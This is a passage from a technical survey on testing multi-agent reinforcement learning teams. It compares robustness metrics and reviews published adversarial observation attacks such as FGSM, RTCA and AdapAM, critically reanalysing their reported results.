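where q_α is the return below which a fraction α of the cases fall. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the mirror image for costs such as latency, where the high values are the bad ones, and recommends reporting worst-case and tail figures for safety-critical tasks. In the example above, the average over the worst 20% of perturbations is 4.5 for A and 7 for B.

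The tester should also state whether the tail contains the worst episodes or the worst perturbations. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) uses the worst of repeated episodes of one frozen policy, where a low return may be due to bad luck. Averaging the episodes for each perturbation before selecting the worst perturbations removes most of the effect of luck.

### Reward kept and games won

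Two reasonable metrics can give very different impressions of the same test. On the map with three Stalkers and five Zealots, the one-victim attack on Zhou and Liu's QMIX team cut its win rate by about 64%, from 90% to 32%, but cut its average reward by only 16%, from 19.52 to 16.35.

The difference arises because units in this game earn reward for damaging and killing enemies, with a bonus for victory, up to a total of 20. A team that narrowly loses has already collected most of the available reward. When the adversary distorted two units' observations at each step, the team lost every game but still earned 12.70, or 65% of its nominal reward.

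A share of reward is thus hard to interpret unless zero means something. Li and colleagues, who compare training settings across tasks with different reward scales, measure each return from that of an untrained policy:

(R − R_untrained) / (R_default − R_untrained).

A perturbed policy can be scored the same way. Zhou and Liu don't report a figure for an untrained team, but the 12.70 of the team that always lost can stand in for it. On that scale, the team with one victim kept (16.35 − 12.70) / (19.52 − 12.70), or 54%, of its performance. The plain ratio is misleading when returns are negative, because a team that falls from −50 to −100 appears to have kept 200% of its performance.

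The win rate also has a weakness, because it cannot fall below zero. With two victims, the QMIX and VDN teams both lost every game on this map, but QMIX earned a reward of 12.70 and VDN 9.71, so the QMIX team was still fighting more effectively. Which metric matters more depends on the job. A warehouse team that delivers 84% of its parcels has done most of its work, but a team that must hold a bridge can inflict 84% of the usual damage and still fail.

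### When does an episode count as failed?

Many tasks have no clear win, so the tester needs a failure threshold. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, count an episode as failed if its return falls below a threshold derived from ordinary episodes of the same policy. They vary only the starting state and use no attacks, but testers can use the same thresholds in tests with perturbations.

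One option is to count an episode as a failure if its return falls below θ = μ − kσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the ordinary returns. If returns followed a normal distribution, k = 2 would label about 2.3% of episodes as failures. Gross and colleagues found that their policies failed between 0% and 5.6% of the time over 25,000 episodes per environment. They use this threshold to describe a single policy, because it lies a known distance from that policy's mean.

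The failure rate depends heavily on the shape of the distribution. Suppose a team earns 100 in 80% of its episodes and nothing in the other 20%. Its mean is 80 and its standard deviation is 40, so the threshold for k = 2, two standard deviations below the mean, is 0. No episode scores below 0, so the failure rate is 0% even though the team earns nothing in a fifth of its episodes.

The other option is to set θ at a low quantile of the ordinary returns, such as the 5th percentile. This requires no assumption about the distribution and gives every policy roughly the same starting failure rate of 5%. Gross and colleagues use it to compare how well different search methods find failures in environments with different reward scales. The starting rate can exceed 5% when many episodes tie at the threshold. In Coin Collector, a game in which two agents gather coins on a grid, it was 8.6% for the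 team whose agents shared one network. With the k = 2 threshold, Coin Collector policies had looked the most robust, failing in at most 0.04% of episodes.

Neither threshold shows whether a policy performs well, because both are set relative to the policy's own performance. In Simple Spread, where agents must cover a set of landmarks without colliding, an early version of one two-agent team averaged −193 and the final version −57, but both had a 5% failure rate by construction. To compare policies or decide whether to deploy one, the tester needs a threshold taken from the task, such as a minimum number of deliveries per hour. The threshold must also stay fixed once the perturbations begin, because a 5th percentile recalculated from the perturbed episodes would give a failure rate of about 5% no matter how much the perturbations lowered performance.

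Coin Collector also shows why a test should report a failure rate alongside the average reward. From random starting states, the team with the shared network earned 21.41 on average and failed in 8.6% of episodes. Gross and colleagues then used a genetic search, with a filter based on disagreement between the agents' Q-values, to select starting states likely to lead to failure. In the 7,941 selected episodes, the average reward rose to 27.55 and the failure rate to 25.0%. The average alone would suggest that the search had found easier cases, even though the team failed almost three times as often. The selected episodes were more extreme in both directions, and the good ones outweighed the bad ones in the average.

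A test can also lower the average without clearly raising the failure rate. In Simple Spread with two agents and a shared network, filtering random starting states lowered the average from −56.58 to −59.11, which was statistically significant, but raised the failure rate only from 5.0% to 5.5%, which was not. Many episodes became slightly worse without becoming bad enough to fail.

### Safety violations

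A reward threshold catches unsafe behaviour only to the extent that the reward penalises it. In Simple Spread, a collision lowers an agent's reward by 1 point, while the two-agent teams typically score around −57 with shared training and −35 with separate training. Gross and colleagues found that, with shared training, collisions occurred in 22.1% of failed episodes and 15.9% of the rest. With separate training, they occurred in 47.6% of failed episodes and 21.7% of the rest.

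Failed episodes were thus more likely to contain a collision. But only about 5% of episodes failed, so these rates imply that about nine in ten episodes with a collision passed the reward test. A tester who cares about collisions has to count them directly, and preferably record how severe they were.

The event also has to distinguish good episodes from bad ones. Coin Collector and a second game, Knight Wizard Zombies, have built-in conditions that end an episode, but these occurred in every episode that Gross and colleagues recorded, so a failure rate based on them would have been 100% for every test method.

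### Regret against a reference policy

Regret is the return of a reference policy minus the return of the tested policy under the same perturbation. It distinguishes poor decisions from situations in which no policy could succeed. When robot 1 has a dead motor, for example, no policy could lift the crate, so the lifting team's worst-case return and its regret are both 0. Using regret would also avoid penalizing a policy for an impossible test, such as a power grid whose lower voltage limit exceeds its upper one.

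The reference for measuring regret is hard to obtain. The natural choice is a policy trained for the perturbation being tested, which may require a separate training run for each perturbation. If training doesn't find the best possible policy, the measured regret will be too low. Low regret also doesn't guarantee safety, because a team that drops a crate on someone has done harm even if no other team could have held the crate.

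A related quantity for competitive games is the Nash gap, which measures how much players could gain by changing their own policies while their opponents keep theirs. The gap is zero at a Nash equilibrium. A large gap suggests that an opponent could exploit the policy, even if the policy did well against the opponents in the test. *Toward Online Robust Zero-Sum Markov Games with Function Approximation* reports an approximate Nash gap alongside nominal and worst-case returns.

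### Performance as the budget grows

The ranking of teams by win rate can change with the attack budget. Under one of the learned attacks that Zhou and Liu ran, the QMIX team of two Stalkers and three Zealots won 87% of its games with one victim per step, while the team of eight Marines won 77%. With two victims per step, the mixed team won 10% and the Marines won 52%. Two victims are 40% of a team of five but 25% of a team of eight, which probably accounts for part of the reversal.

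A curve of win rate against the number of victims shows how the teams rank, where the ranking changes, and the largest budget at which each team still meets a requirement. If the requirement were to win half the games, the Marines would meet it with up to two victims and the mixed team with only one. For sensor errors, the horizontal axis would be the size limit ε. The attack should be as strong as the tester can make it at every point, or the curve may flatten only because the search became harder.

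### Robustness and resilience

All the quantities so far can describe performance while a perturbation is present. A team may also have to recover after a gust has passed or a radio link has returned. Li and colleagues define the two properties as separate expected returns:

J_robust(π) = E[ Σ γᵗrₜ from t = 0 | u ∼ U, s₀ ∼ ρ₀, u present ]

J_resilience(π) = E[ Σ γᵗrₜ from t = tᵤ | u ∼ U, sᵤ ∼ ρᵤ, u absent ]

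Here U is a probability distribution over perturbations and ρ₀ is the usual distribution of starting states. For resilience, the perturbation has pushed the team into a disturbed state sᵤ, drawn from ρᵤ, by time tᵤ. The policy then continues from there with no further perturbation.

Two cases with simulated quadrotors show that a policy can have one property without the other. In the first, each of two drones has to fly to its own goal. While their observations were under attack, the drones reached roughly the right area, but small control errors kept pushing them out of position, so the policy was not robust. It was still resilient, because after the attack ended both drones reached their goals much as they would have without it.

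In the other case, two drones share a goal in a field of obstacles. With more and larger obstacles than in training, they still reached it with minor collisions. The resilience test then removed the extra obstacles and started the drones in the disturbed state, which happened to be close to the goal. One accelerated too hard and overshot, and after turning back neither drone could settle. This policy was robust but not resilient. Li and colleagues attribute the failure to observation histories that resembled those from training but called for a different response. (The headings for the two cases appear to be swapped in their appendix, but the descriptions are clear.)

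The resilience formula measures return rather than speed of recovery, so a team that recovers at once and then works slowly can score the same as one that recovers late and works fast. A tester can also report the number of steps until performance is back within, say, 10% of normal. The formula is meant to separate resilience from robustness, but it can mix the two. Li and colleagues start each resilience test from a state that the policy itself reached under perturbation, and a less robust policy may well end up in a worse state. Starting all policies from the same set of disturbed states would make the comparison fairer.

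### How evenly does the team divide its reward?

A team's total return can hold up while one member does badly. If agents receive individual rewards, a test can also measure how evenly the team divides them. Wang and Xie do this in FairTest, published in September 2026, using Jain's index:

J = (Σ xᵢ)² / (N · Σ xᵢ²),

where xᵢ is agent i's total reward in the episode and N is the number of agents. The index is 1 when all agents earn the same and 1/N when one agent earns everything. It cannot reveal anything about a team with a fully shared reward, where every agent always has the same total.

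Jain, Chiu and Hawe introduced the index in 1984 to measure how fairly computer resources are shared. In *A Quantitative Measure Of Fairness And Discrimination For Resource Allocation*, they required a fairness measure to be independent of scale. Multiplying every reward by the same number leaves the index unchanged, but adding the same number to every reward changes it. This matters in Predator-Prey, one of FairTest's environments, where each of the three predators earns the negative of its distance to the prey at every step.

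Suppose two predators finish with totals of −10 and the third, which lagged behind, with −100. The index is (−120)² / (3 × 10,200) = 0.47, well below FairTest's failure threshold of 0.80 for this environment. Now add 200 to each total, for example by giving every predator 2 extra points per step over 100 steps. The totals become 190, 190 and 100, and the index becomes 480² / (3 × 82,200) = 0.93. The episode now counts as fair, even though the predators behaved identically and, in episodes of fixed length, the bonus would not change which policy is best.

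Wang and Xie set their thresholds from the scores of ordinary episodes, but even a well-chosen threshold cannot solve this problem, because moving the zero point can also change which episode looks fairer. Agent totals of −10, −10 and −40 give an index of 0.67, while −100, −100 and −190 give 0.90, so the first episode looks less fair even though the gap between its best and worst agents is a third as large. After adding 200 to each total, the indices are 0.99 and 0.73, and the second episode looks less fair. *The Optimization Trilemma* (2026) defines the index only for non-negative values, where zero usually has a natural meaning such as "received nothing". For distances, a tester could instead report the gap between the best and worst agents in metres.

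The index can also fall when nobody is worse off. If three agents earn 10 each and one then earns 20, the index drops from 1 to 0.89. *How to measure efficiency?* (2007) points out this flaw. The allocation with the best index may therefore waste reward that an agent could have had, so a test should report the team's return alongside the index.

#### How FairTest searches

Wang and Xie use a genetic algorithm to look for episodes with a low index. Three fitness functions guide it, and the search tries to minimise all of them:

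- **Measured fairness** is Jain's index for an episode that has already run.
- **Predicted fairness** is the probability that an episode is fair, according to a random forest. This classifier uses a coarse summary of the agents' Q-values, together with each agent's accumulated reward and statistics about how the rewards are spread.
- **Decision certainty** is the average, over agents and steps, of Σ pₖ², where pₖ is the probability of action k after converting Q-values to probabilities. With two actions, it is 0.5 when the policy is indifferent and close to 1 when it strongly prefers one. A low value marks episodes where a small change could alter a decision.

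Each of three rounds starts with 7,500 random episodes. FairTest keeps 1,500 of them, favouring those with the best trade-offs between low predicted fairness and low certainty, and then evolves them for three generations. Mutation restores an episode to a random step, changes the agents' positions and speeds, and lets the frozen policy continue from there. Crossover joins the start of one episode to the end of another at a step where the team was in a similar situation. The joined episode may be impossible, so FairTest runs it after the search to check. FairTest counts a failure only if an executed episode has an index at or below the threshold.

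The tests covered teams trained with QMIX and with independent Q-learning (IQL), in which each agent learns alone. The environments were Predator-Prey, a three-agent version of Simple Spread, and Level-Based Foraging, where agents of different strengths collect food and may need to work together to do so. The foraging threshold was 0.67, the score when two agents share the reward equally and the third gets nothing. The baselines were random testing; GMT, which generates unusual starting states; MASTest, which searches for diverse team behaviour; and STARLA, a genetic search designed for single agents. The table shows the average number of failures over ten runs.

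| Environment and algorithm | Random | GMT | MASTest | STARLA | FairTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Spread, IQL | 84 | 546 | 1 | 39 | 1,127 |
| Simple Spread, QMIX | 96 | 736 | 35 | 44 | 1,055 |
| Foraging, IQL | 4,702 | 6,576 | 4,323 | 2,304 | 20,592 |
| Foraging, QMIX | 4,707 | 6,369 | 4,040 | 1,555 | 19,403 |
| Predator-Prey, IQL | 883 | 499 | 50 | 202 | 4,523 |
| Predator-Prey, QMIX | 433 | 273 | 47 | 238 | 1,931 |

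FairTest found the most failures everywhere, but two of the counts exceed the stated budget of 18,000 episodes per run. That budget equals twelve batches of 1,500 episodes, the number needed for three rounds, each with one initial population and three generations. It therefore seems to omit the 22,500 random episodes that supply the candidates. If FairTest ran 40,500 episodes and its rivals 18,000, its lead over random testing in Predator-Prey would shrink from about fivefold to about twofold per episode, and its lead over GMT in Simple Spread would disappear.

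In Predator-Prey with IQL, most of FairTest's advantage came from the step that selects promising candidates. The search found 908 failures with no fitness function and 1,046 with all three, and adding the selection step raised the count to 4,523. Those candidates have already been run, and the classifier's inputs include the rewards used to calculate Jain's index, so much of the selection may consist of picking out episodes already known to be unfair and running them again.

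The metric also affects how test methods compare. Wang and Xie also measured coverage, the share of regions in the state space that the failed episodes visited. GMT had higher coverage than FairTest in both foraging tests and in Simple Spread with QMIX, where GMT covered 53% of the regions and FairTest covered 44%. A developer who wants many unfair episodes for retraining might prefer FairTest, but one who wants to know how widely the problem occurs could learn more from GMT's smaller, more varied set.

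## How are the worst observation errors found, and which agents should they affect?

To find the most damaging observation error, a tester must choose which agent to mislead, which wrong action to aim for, and how to change the observation to produce that action. The simplest attacks address only how to change the observation.

### Following the gradient

Guo and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) for MARLSafe's state test. FGSM uses the network's gradient to move every feature of the observation by the full budget ε in the direction that makes the agent's normal action look worse. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recalculates the gradient after each one, and moves the observation back into the permitted set whenever a step takes it outside. Both methods began as ways to fool image classifiers.

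Following the gradient does more damage than random noise because all of its changes push the decision the same way. Suppose a robot chooses between "lift" and "wait" using a weighted sum of 100 features, where each weight is 0.1 or −0.1. With ε = 0.1, FGSM changes every feature in the harmful direction and shifts the sum by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. Uniform noise of the same size typically shifts it by only about 0.06, because the changes partly cancel. A neural network often behaves much like a weighted sum when its inputs change only slightly. This helps explain why random noise of up to 0.1 on one or two units never lowered a team's win rate by more than 10 percentage points in Zhou and Liu's tests.

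FGSM's objective is a weakness when attacking a team because it only makes the normal action look worse to the agent, regardless of how harmful the replacement is. In a combat game, a unit that should attack one enemy may instead attack the enemy next to it, which does the team almost no harm.

### Choosing a harmful action first

In the first study of such attacks on cooperative teams, *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) attacked a QMIX team of two Stalkers and three Zealots in SMAC. They always targeted the same Stalker, chosen in advance. Applying plain FGSM to its observations did less harm than making it act at random. The team won 28.7% of its games under FGSM and 3.4% with the random Stalker.

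Their own attack has two stages. First, they treat the other four units as part of the environment and use reinforcement learning to train a new policy for the Stalker to minimize the team's reward. Then, at each step, they change the Stalker's observation until its original, frozen network chooses the same action as the harmful policy.

For the second stage they adapted JSMA, a method that changes only a few influential features. They found that changes that raise the target action's value often raise the other actions' values too. The Stalker's health, for example, affects the expected return whatever the Stalker does. They therefore changed features in pairs, choosing pairs that raised the target action's value and lowered the others, and tried again with larger steps when an attempt failed.

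The attack cut the team's average reward from 20 to 9.4, and the team went from winning about 99% of its games to losing all of them. Lin and colleagues also controlled the Stalker directly for 500 games per method to see how much of this damage depends on the choice of action.

| How the Stalker chooses its action | Team reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Normal policy | 20.00 | 99.8% |
| At random | 11.10 | 3.4% |
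| Lowest value in its own network | 10.52 | 1.0% |
| Learned harmful policy | 9.39 | 0% |

The learned policy reduced reward by 10.6 points, and random actions alone reduced it by 8.9. Most of the damage therefore came from the team of five lacking a useful Stalker, and careful planning added a little more. In replays, the Stalker walked away from its team, hid until the others were nearly dead, and then usually went to the enemy and died, much like the traitor in the MARLSafe tests.

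Comparing perturbation sizes also requires looking at the change to each feature, not just the total. JSMA's changes to the Stalker's 96 features added up to 8.3 on average. A limit of 0.1 per feature would allow a similar total of 9.6, but JSMA can concentrate its total on a few features. Changing an enemy's health by 1 makes a healthy enemy appear dead, which an attack limited to 0.1 per feature can't do.

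### Predicting failure and choosing victims

Training a harmful policy takes many episodes, and the tester has to repeat the training for each new victim. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking c-MARL More Effectively*, replaced it with a learned model of the environment. Their main tests used MADDPG teams that control simulated robots, with each agent moving some of the joints. The attack, called c-MBA, works as follows:

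1. Collect a million transitions with the trained policy and a random one, and train a network f to predict the next state from the current state and joint action.
2. Choose a failure state. An expert can specify it, such as zero forward speed for a running robot, or the tester can take the state that followed the lowest reward in the data.
3. At each step, use PGD to find the observation change that brings the predicted next state f(s, **a**) as close as possible to the failure state.

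On a four-legged robot with one agent per leg and one victim, c-MBA used observation errors limited to 0.05 per feature. It lowered the reward by 66% more on average than an attack adapted from Lin and colleagues, and by about nine times as much as uniform noise. The attack worked about as well when its model was trained on a fifth of the data in a single pass, although the model's prediction error rose from 0.33 to 0.79, compared with 1.24 for an untrained network. Presumably a rough model is enough to show which way to push the robot.

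Pham and colleagues also let the victims change during the episode. Finding the exact best subset of agents is a hard combinatorial problem, so they trained a small network to divide the perturbation among all the agents in continuous shares. They adjusted the shares and the perturbation together, then kept only the agents with the largest shares as victims.

On a HalfCheetah robot with six agents, one per joint, this learned selection reduced the reward by 33% more than attacking fixed victims and 80% more than choosing victims at random, so random selection did about 74% as much damage as fixed victims. Choosing the victims that looked best to attack at each step also did slightly less damage than keeping them fixed. Pham and colleagues report that random and step-by-step selection were less effective than the best fixed victims in most of their tests. A likely reason is that an agent disturbed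 for one step can correct itself at the next, before its errors build up.

### How RTCA works

Many of the results from Zhou and Liu described earlier used robustness testing on critical agents (RTCA). This method chooses its victims again at every step.

The first stage is to learn the joint value function described earlier from the frozen team's play. At each step, Zhou and Liu record the state, joint action, reward, next state and next joint action, whose initials give the learning algorithm Sarsa its name. They then train a value network Q̃ to reduce the squared error

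[r + γQ̃(s′, **a**′) − Q̃(s, **a**)]².

Sarsa uses **a**′, the next action the team actually took, so Q̃ estimates the return of this particular team, including its mistakes. The better-known Q-learning algorithm would use the best possible next action instead.

Next, RTCA searches for the victims and actions with the lowest predicted value by differential evolution, a search method that combines existing candidates to make new ones. With one victim, a candidate consists of two numbers, the label of a unit and the label of an action. The search starts with 400 random candidates and creates new ones by the rule

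D_new = D₁ + 0.5(D₂ − D₃).

For example, the rule combines (unit 3, action 6), (unit 7, action 2) and (unit 5, action 4) into (unit 4, action 5). The algorithm then replaces some of these numbers with those of an existing candidate and keeps the result if Q̃ predicts a lower return.

Finally, RTCA changes each victim's observation by one FGSM step that makes the harmful action more likely and the normal action less likely. The other agents see correct observations. The whole search then starts again at the next step. (Anyone reimplementing RTCA should know that the published formulas omit the square in the Sarsa loss and have a plus sign in the observation step where a minus is needed.)

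With one or two victims, a tester could check every combination of victims and actions instead of using the evolutionary search. On the map with eight units per side, a unit has at most 14 actions: four moves, stopping, doing nothing, and attacking any of eight enemies. That makes 112 combinations for one victim, fewer than the 400 candidates in the search's initial population. Two victims give 5,488 combinations, which is still manageable. The search also does arithmetic on labels as if they were quantities, although unit 4 need not resemble units 3 and 5. In a test with one victim, the QMIX team won 39%, 32% and 29% of its games against searches with populations of 10, 400 and 1,000, a difference of about three games between the smallest and largest populations.

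A more important limit is that RTCA, unlike the learned policy for the hiding Stalker, cannot plan a long sequence of harmful actions. Q̃ predicts what happens if the team plays almost normally after the current step, so RTCA looks for the worst single disruption at each moment.

### What RTCA found

Zhou and Liu compared RTCA with random noise, FGSM, PGD and two methods originally designed to attack single agents, ATLA and PAAD. ATLA trains an adversary by reinforcement learning to produce the entire false observation. In PAAD, a learned "director" chooses the harmful action and an "actor" calculates the observation change that should produce it. Each attack could change each feature by at most 0.1 and ran for 32 games. The table shows the percentage of games the team won when one agent was attacked per step.

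| Team | No attack | Random | FGSM | PGD | ATLA | PAAD | RTCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 Marines, QMIX | 97 | 100 | 90 | 87 | 97 | 77 | 84 |
| 8 Marines, VDN | 100 | 100 | 68 | 74 | 97 | 87 | 68 |
| 2 Stalkers, 3 Zealots, QMIX | 97 | 100 | 65 | 65 | 97 | 87 | 52 |
| 2 Stalkers, 3 Zealots, VDN | 90 | 94 | 45 | 45 | 94 | 48 | 52 |
| 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots, QMIX | 90 | 94 | 65 | 61 | 84 | 65 | 32 |
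| 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots, VDN | 84 | 74 | 42 | 23 | 77 | 52 | 6 |
| 3 Stalkers, 6 Zealots, QMIX | 90 | 90 | 61 | 55 | 94 | 48 | 35 |

Counting the same tests with two victims, RTCA reduced the team's win rate the most in 7 of 14 settings, tied for the most in 4, and did worse than another attack in 3. One of those 3 was the QMIX Marines with one victim, where the team won 77% of games under PAAD and 84% under RTCA. Zhou and Liu explain that all eight Marines do the same job, so a randomly chosen victim is often a critical one. The other two were with the VDN team of two Stalkers and three Zealots. Zhou and Liu suggest that this team's weaker play gave Q̃ poor data to learn from.

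Many of these differences are small for a sample of 32 games. The 7-point gap between PAAD and RTCA is about two games. Two win rates near 50% would have to differ by about 25 points to be statistically significant, and RTCA beats the next-best method by that much only against the QMIX team of three Stalkers and five Zealots. RTCA also produced the lowest win rate in three of the other six rows, which makes an overall advantage plausible, but its size is uncertain.

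ATLA did little more harm than random noise. Its adversary has to choose a value for every feature of every agent's observation, which Zhou and Liu think is too much for it to learn. Because the attack was weak, withstanding it is little evidence that a team is robust.

The learned value function mattered mainly for VDN. When Zhou and Liu replaced Q̃ with VDN's own values, the one-victim attack became weaker on every map. On the smallest team, the win rate was 87% with VDN's values and 52% with Q̃. For QMIX, the two sets of values gave closer results, and against the Marines the attack was stronger with QMIX's own values, with a win rate of 74% compared with 84% for Q̃. This fits the lifting example, which QMIX could represent and VDN could not.

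Zhou and Liu also attacked each team using a value function learned from the other team's play. This weakened the attack on the QMIX team of three Stalkers and five Zealots, which won 32% of its games when attacked with its own function and 48% when attacked with VDN's. But the VDN Marines won 68% of their games when attacked with their own function and only 29% when attacked with QMIX's. The normal RTCA run therefore missed a much more damaging attack within the same budget, and its 68% win rate overstated the team's robustness.

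They see this transfer as promising for black-box attacks, but only the value function came from the other team. The last stage still used the gradients of the policy under attack.

### Better victims or better perturbations?

RTCA chose its victims, while each rival received a new random victim at every step. Zhou and Liu did this for fairness, since RTCA's victims also change. But the table therefore doesn't show whether RTCA won by choosing better victims, choosing worse actions for them, or changing their observations more effectively. The results from Pham and colleagues suggest that choosing victims at random weakens an attack, and that the rivals would have been stronger with even one well-chosen victim kept for the whole game. ATLA and PAAD were also at a disadvantage because they trained with every unit as a victim but were tested with only one or two.

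In one of Zhou and Liu's own tests, all eight units on the map with three Stalkers and five Zealots are victims, so neither method has to choose among them. Both methods caused defeat in every game, but PAAD did more damage to the rewards. It reduced the QMIX team's reward to 8.26, compared with 9.13 under RTCA, and the VDN team's to 4.86, compared with 6.02. The test favors PAAD, which had trained under exactly this condition, but it suggests that much of RTCA's lead with one victim came from choosing the victim.

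A cleaner experiment would combine every way of choosing victims with every way of perturbing them, including FGSM on RTCA's victims and RTCA's targeted changes on random ones. Random victims are still common in comparisons. For example, *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an FGSM baseline that draws one agent uniformly at each step. This is not a problem if every compared method chooses victims the same way.

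RTCA also requires a lot of access. Its value network takes the global state and every agent's actions as inputs, and its last stage needs the policy's gradients. A developer testing a team in a simulator has this access, but an attacker who has only taken over one robot's camera does not.

### Attacks without the policy's gradients

*Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces AdapAM, which removes the need for gradients from the policy under attack. One network selects a victim from the current state, and another selects the harmful action for that victim. Both learn by reinforcement learning from the team's losses, so unlike RTCA, they can optimize the attack over the whole episode.

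To produce the harmful action, AdapAM trains a proxy network for each agent to imitate the agent's recorded responses to its observations. It then uses the proxy's gradients to find a small observation change that makes the proxy choose the harmful action, and feeds the changed observation to the real agent. This works to the extent that the real agent and its proxy make the same mistakes.

Chen and colleagues tested AdapAM in eight environments from SMAC, Google Research Football and the Multi-Agent Particle Environments. In six of the eight, AdapAM did more damage than four other attacks when each attacked one victim per step. A QMIX team of eight Marines lost every game under AdapAM. The team won 17% of its games against an attack that selects victims by differential evolution, as RTCA does, and 32% against Lin and colleagues' method, which uses a fixed victim. A second team of Marines,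 trained against a varied set of attackers, normally won 94% of its games but also lost every game under AdapAM.

In the two largest battles, an attack that perturbed every agent was stronger than AdapAM. In one of them, a team of 27 Marines facing 30 won 94% of its games without an attack, 28% under AdapAM and 23% when all 27 received random perturbations. AdapAM did nearly as much damage by perturbing only one agent per step, though a team that starts outnumbered has little margin for error.

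The attacks did not share a common size limit. Against the eight Marines, AdapAM's largest change to any feature was 0.12, compared with 0.21 for the evolutionary method and 0.33 for the attack on all agents. AdapAM's smaller changes put it at a disadvantage, which strengthens its result. The effect of noise also depends heavily on its size and on how many agents it reaches. Random changes of up to 0.1 to one unit had almost no effect on Zhou and Liu's Marines, while changes of about 0.33 to all eight reduced the win rate to 6%.

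AdapAM is black-box only in the sense that the attacker can't see inside the networks. It uses the global state to select its victim, needs recordings of each agent's observations and actions, and trains in an environment where the attacker can control the victim's actions. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents attacks that use observations alone. One was almost as effective as a white-box attack in two StarCraft tasks, while another was hardly more effective than random noise in several.

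### Choosing among hundreds of agents

Checking every set of victims is possible for eight agents but not for 144, where there are more than 10²² ways to choose 18. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the selection problem is NP-hard. Evaluating even one set also takes a lot of computation, because finding the worst behaviour of the selected agents normally requires training an adversary for them.

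Their solution is to estimate the damage without that training. From recordings of normal play, they learn a pessimistic value for each agent i by subtracting at every step a penalty proportional to

εᵢ + ξ + εᵢξ,

where εᵢ is 1 if the adversary controls agent i and 0 otherwise, and ξ is the fraction of all agents it controls. The penalty also grows with the size of the agent's Q-values. If the adversary controls 18 of 144 agents, ξ is 0.125, so the factor is 0.125 for an ordinary agent and 1.25 for a controlled one. The first term represents the agent's own misbehaviour, the second that of its teammates, and the third the interaction between them.

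The method then selects agents one at a time. A greedy version always adds the agent that lowers the team's estimated value the most, and a second version learns the order of selection by reinforcement learning. After the selection is complete, an adversary trains to control the selected agents, which stay the same throughout the episode. This attack targets actions, but attacks on observations raise the same question of which agents to select. The table shows the team's reward after the attack for some of the 18 tasks. Lower figures mean more damage.

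| Task | Random choice | RTCA's search | Greedy | Learned selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle, 8 of 64 agents | 298 | 301 | 288 | 282 |
| Battle, 18 of 144 agents | 731 | 650 | 611 | 505 |
| Taxi, 4 of 100 agents | 34 | 17 | 8 | 5 |
| Taxi, 16 of 100 agents | 172 | 141 | 154 | 187 |

One of the two new versions did the most damage in 17 of the 18 tasks, and the last row shows the exception. RTCA's search was often little better than a random choice at this scale. In the taxi tasks, the reported rewards rise as the adversary gains more agents, when one would expect them to fall, so those figures are safer to compare within a row than between rows.

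Learned selection beat the greedy version in 10 of the 18 tasks, mostly when more agents were attacked. The lifting task shows how greedy selection can fail. If the adversary can't attack robot 1, disabling robot 2 or robot 3 alone doesn't lower the team's reward, but disabling both lowers it by the full 10. Because disabling either one alone has no effect, a greedy search may use up its limited number of attacks on other robots.

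The estimates correlated strongly with the damage done by fully trained attacks (0.97 in the battle task and 0.91 in the taxi task). They also showed that the weak points were agents on the front line in the battle and taxis near the centre of the map, where most requests occur. A developer could use such estimates to decide which robots need a second sensor.

### Attacks that leave the reward intact

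All of these attacks try to lower the team's reward, so they can miss errors that make the team unsafe while it continues to do its job. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, looked for such errors in teams trained under safety constraints. Training tries to keep these teams' safety cost, which is separate from the reward, below a limit.

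Their MinMax attack first chooses harmful actions for the victims by solving

max over **a**_M, min over **v**_U, of Q(s, **a**_M, **a**_U + **v**_U).

Here **a**_M contains the victims' actions, **a**_U the normal actions of the other agents, and **v**_U the small corrections those agents might make in response. In one version, Q predicts the safety cost, so the attack looks for victim actions that remain dangerous even after the other agents make their best corrections. It then uses PGD to find observation changes that lead the victims to take those actions.

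In one task, six agents jointly control a robotic hand that must turn an object. A team trained with a constrained form of MAPPO had an average reward of 618.7 and a safety cost of 0. An attack that changed three agents' observations by at most 0.06 per feature raised the cost to 21.4, while random noise left it at 0. The reward rose slightly under the attack, to 626.6, so a test that recorded only the reward would have missed the safety problem.

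Zhu and colleagues had every method attack randomly chosen agents, so the choice of victims could not inflate the results. Their comparison therefore isolates the quality of the perturbations better than the RTCA comparison does. A simpler attack that maximised the safety cost without modelling the teammates' response reached 18.6. The improvement to 21.4 is modest, since the standard deviations were above 9.

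They also prove an upper bound on the one-step increase in expected cost that grows with the square of the number of victims. The measured damage grew much more slowly. For a team trained with MACPO, another safe algorithm, the cost rose by about 40 with one victim, 60 with two and 64 with three.

### When a stronger attack does less damage

Against another team on the same task, the MinMax attack with two or three victims did the most damage at a limit of about 0.06. The true worst case cannot become less damaging as the limit grows, because every change allowed at 0.06 is also allowed at 0.10. If the measured damage falls at a larger limit, the search has become less effective, and the tester should carry the worst result found at a smaller limit forward to the larger ones.

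Ahmed (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, tested four agents that had to reach their goals on a shared 8×8 grid without colliding. The agents share one policy network, and each sees the 5×5 area around it. The attack perturbs every agent's observations at every step, so the attacker does not have to choose which agents to target. Success is the share of agents that reach their goals in time.

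Without perturbation, the policy succeeded 95.8% of the time. Ahmed then ran 21 tests with FGSM, PGD and three kinds of sensor noise, and average success fell to 73.3%. Success was lowest, at 2.5%, in a test that Ahmed describes as a single gradient step with a limit of 0.20. PGD is usually the stronger attack, but at the same limit the policy still succeeded 72.5% of the time, even though Ahmed ran PGD from five random starts and kept the most damaging one.

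This may be because both methods are designed to stop each agent from choosing its normal action, without measuring whether the agents block each other. A perturbation that is better at changing individual actions may be worse at causing a traffic jam. An attack designed to cause joint failure, like RTCA or AdapAM, would be a more direct test.

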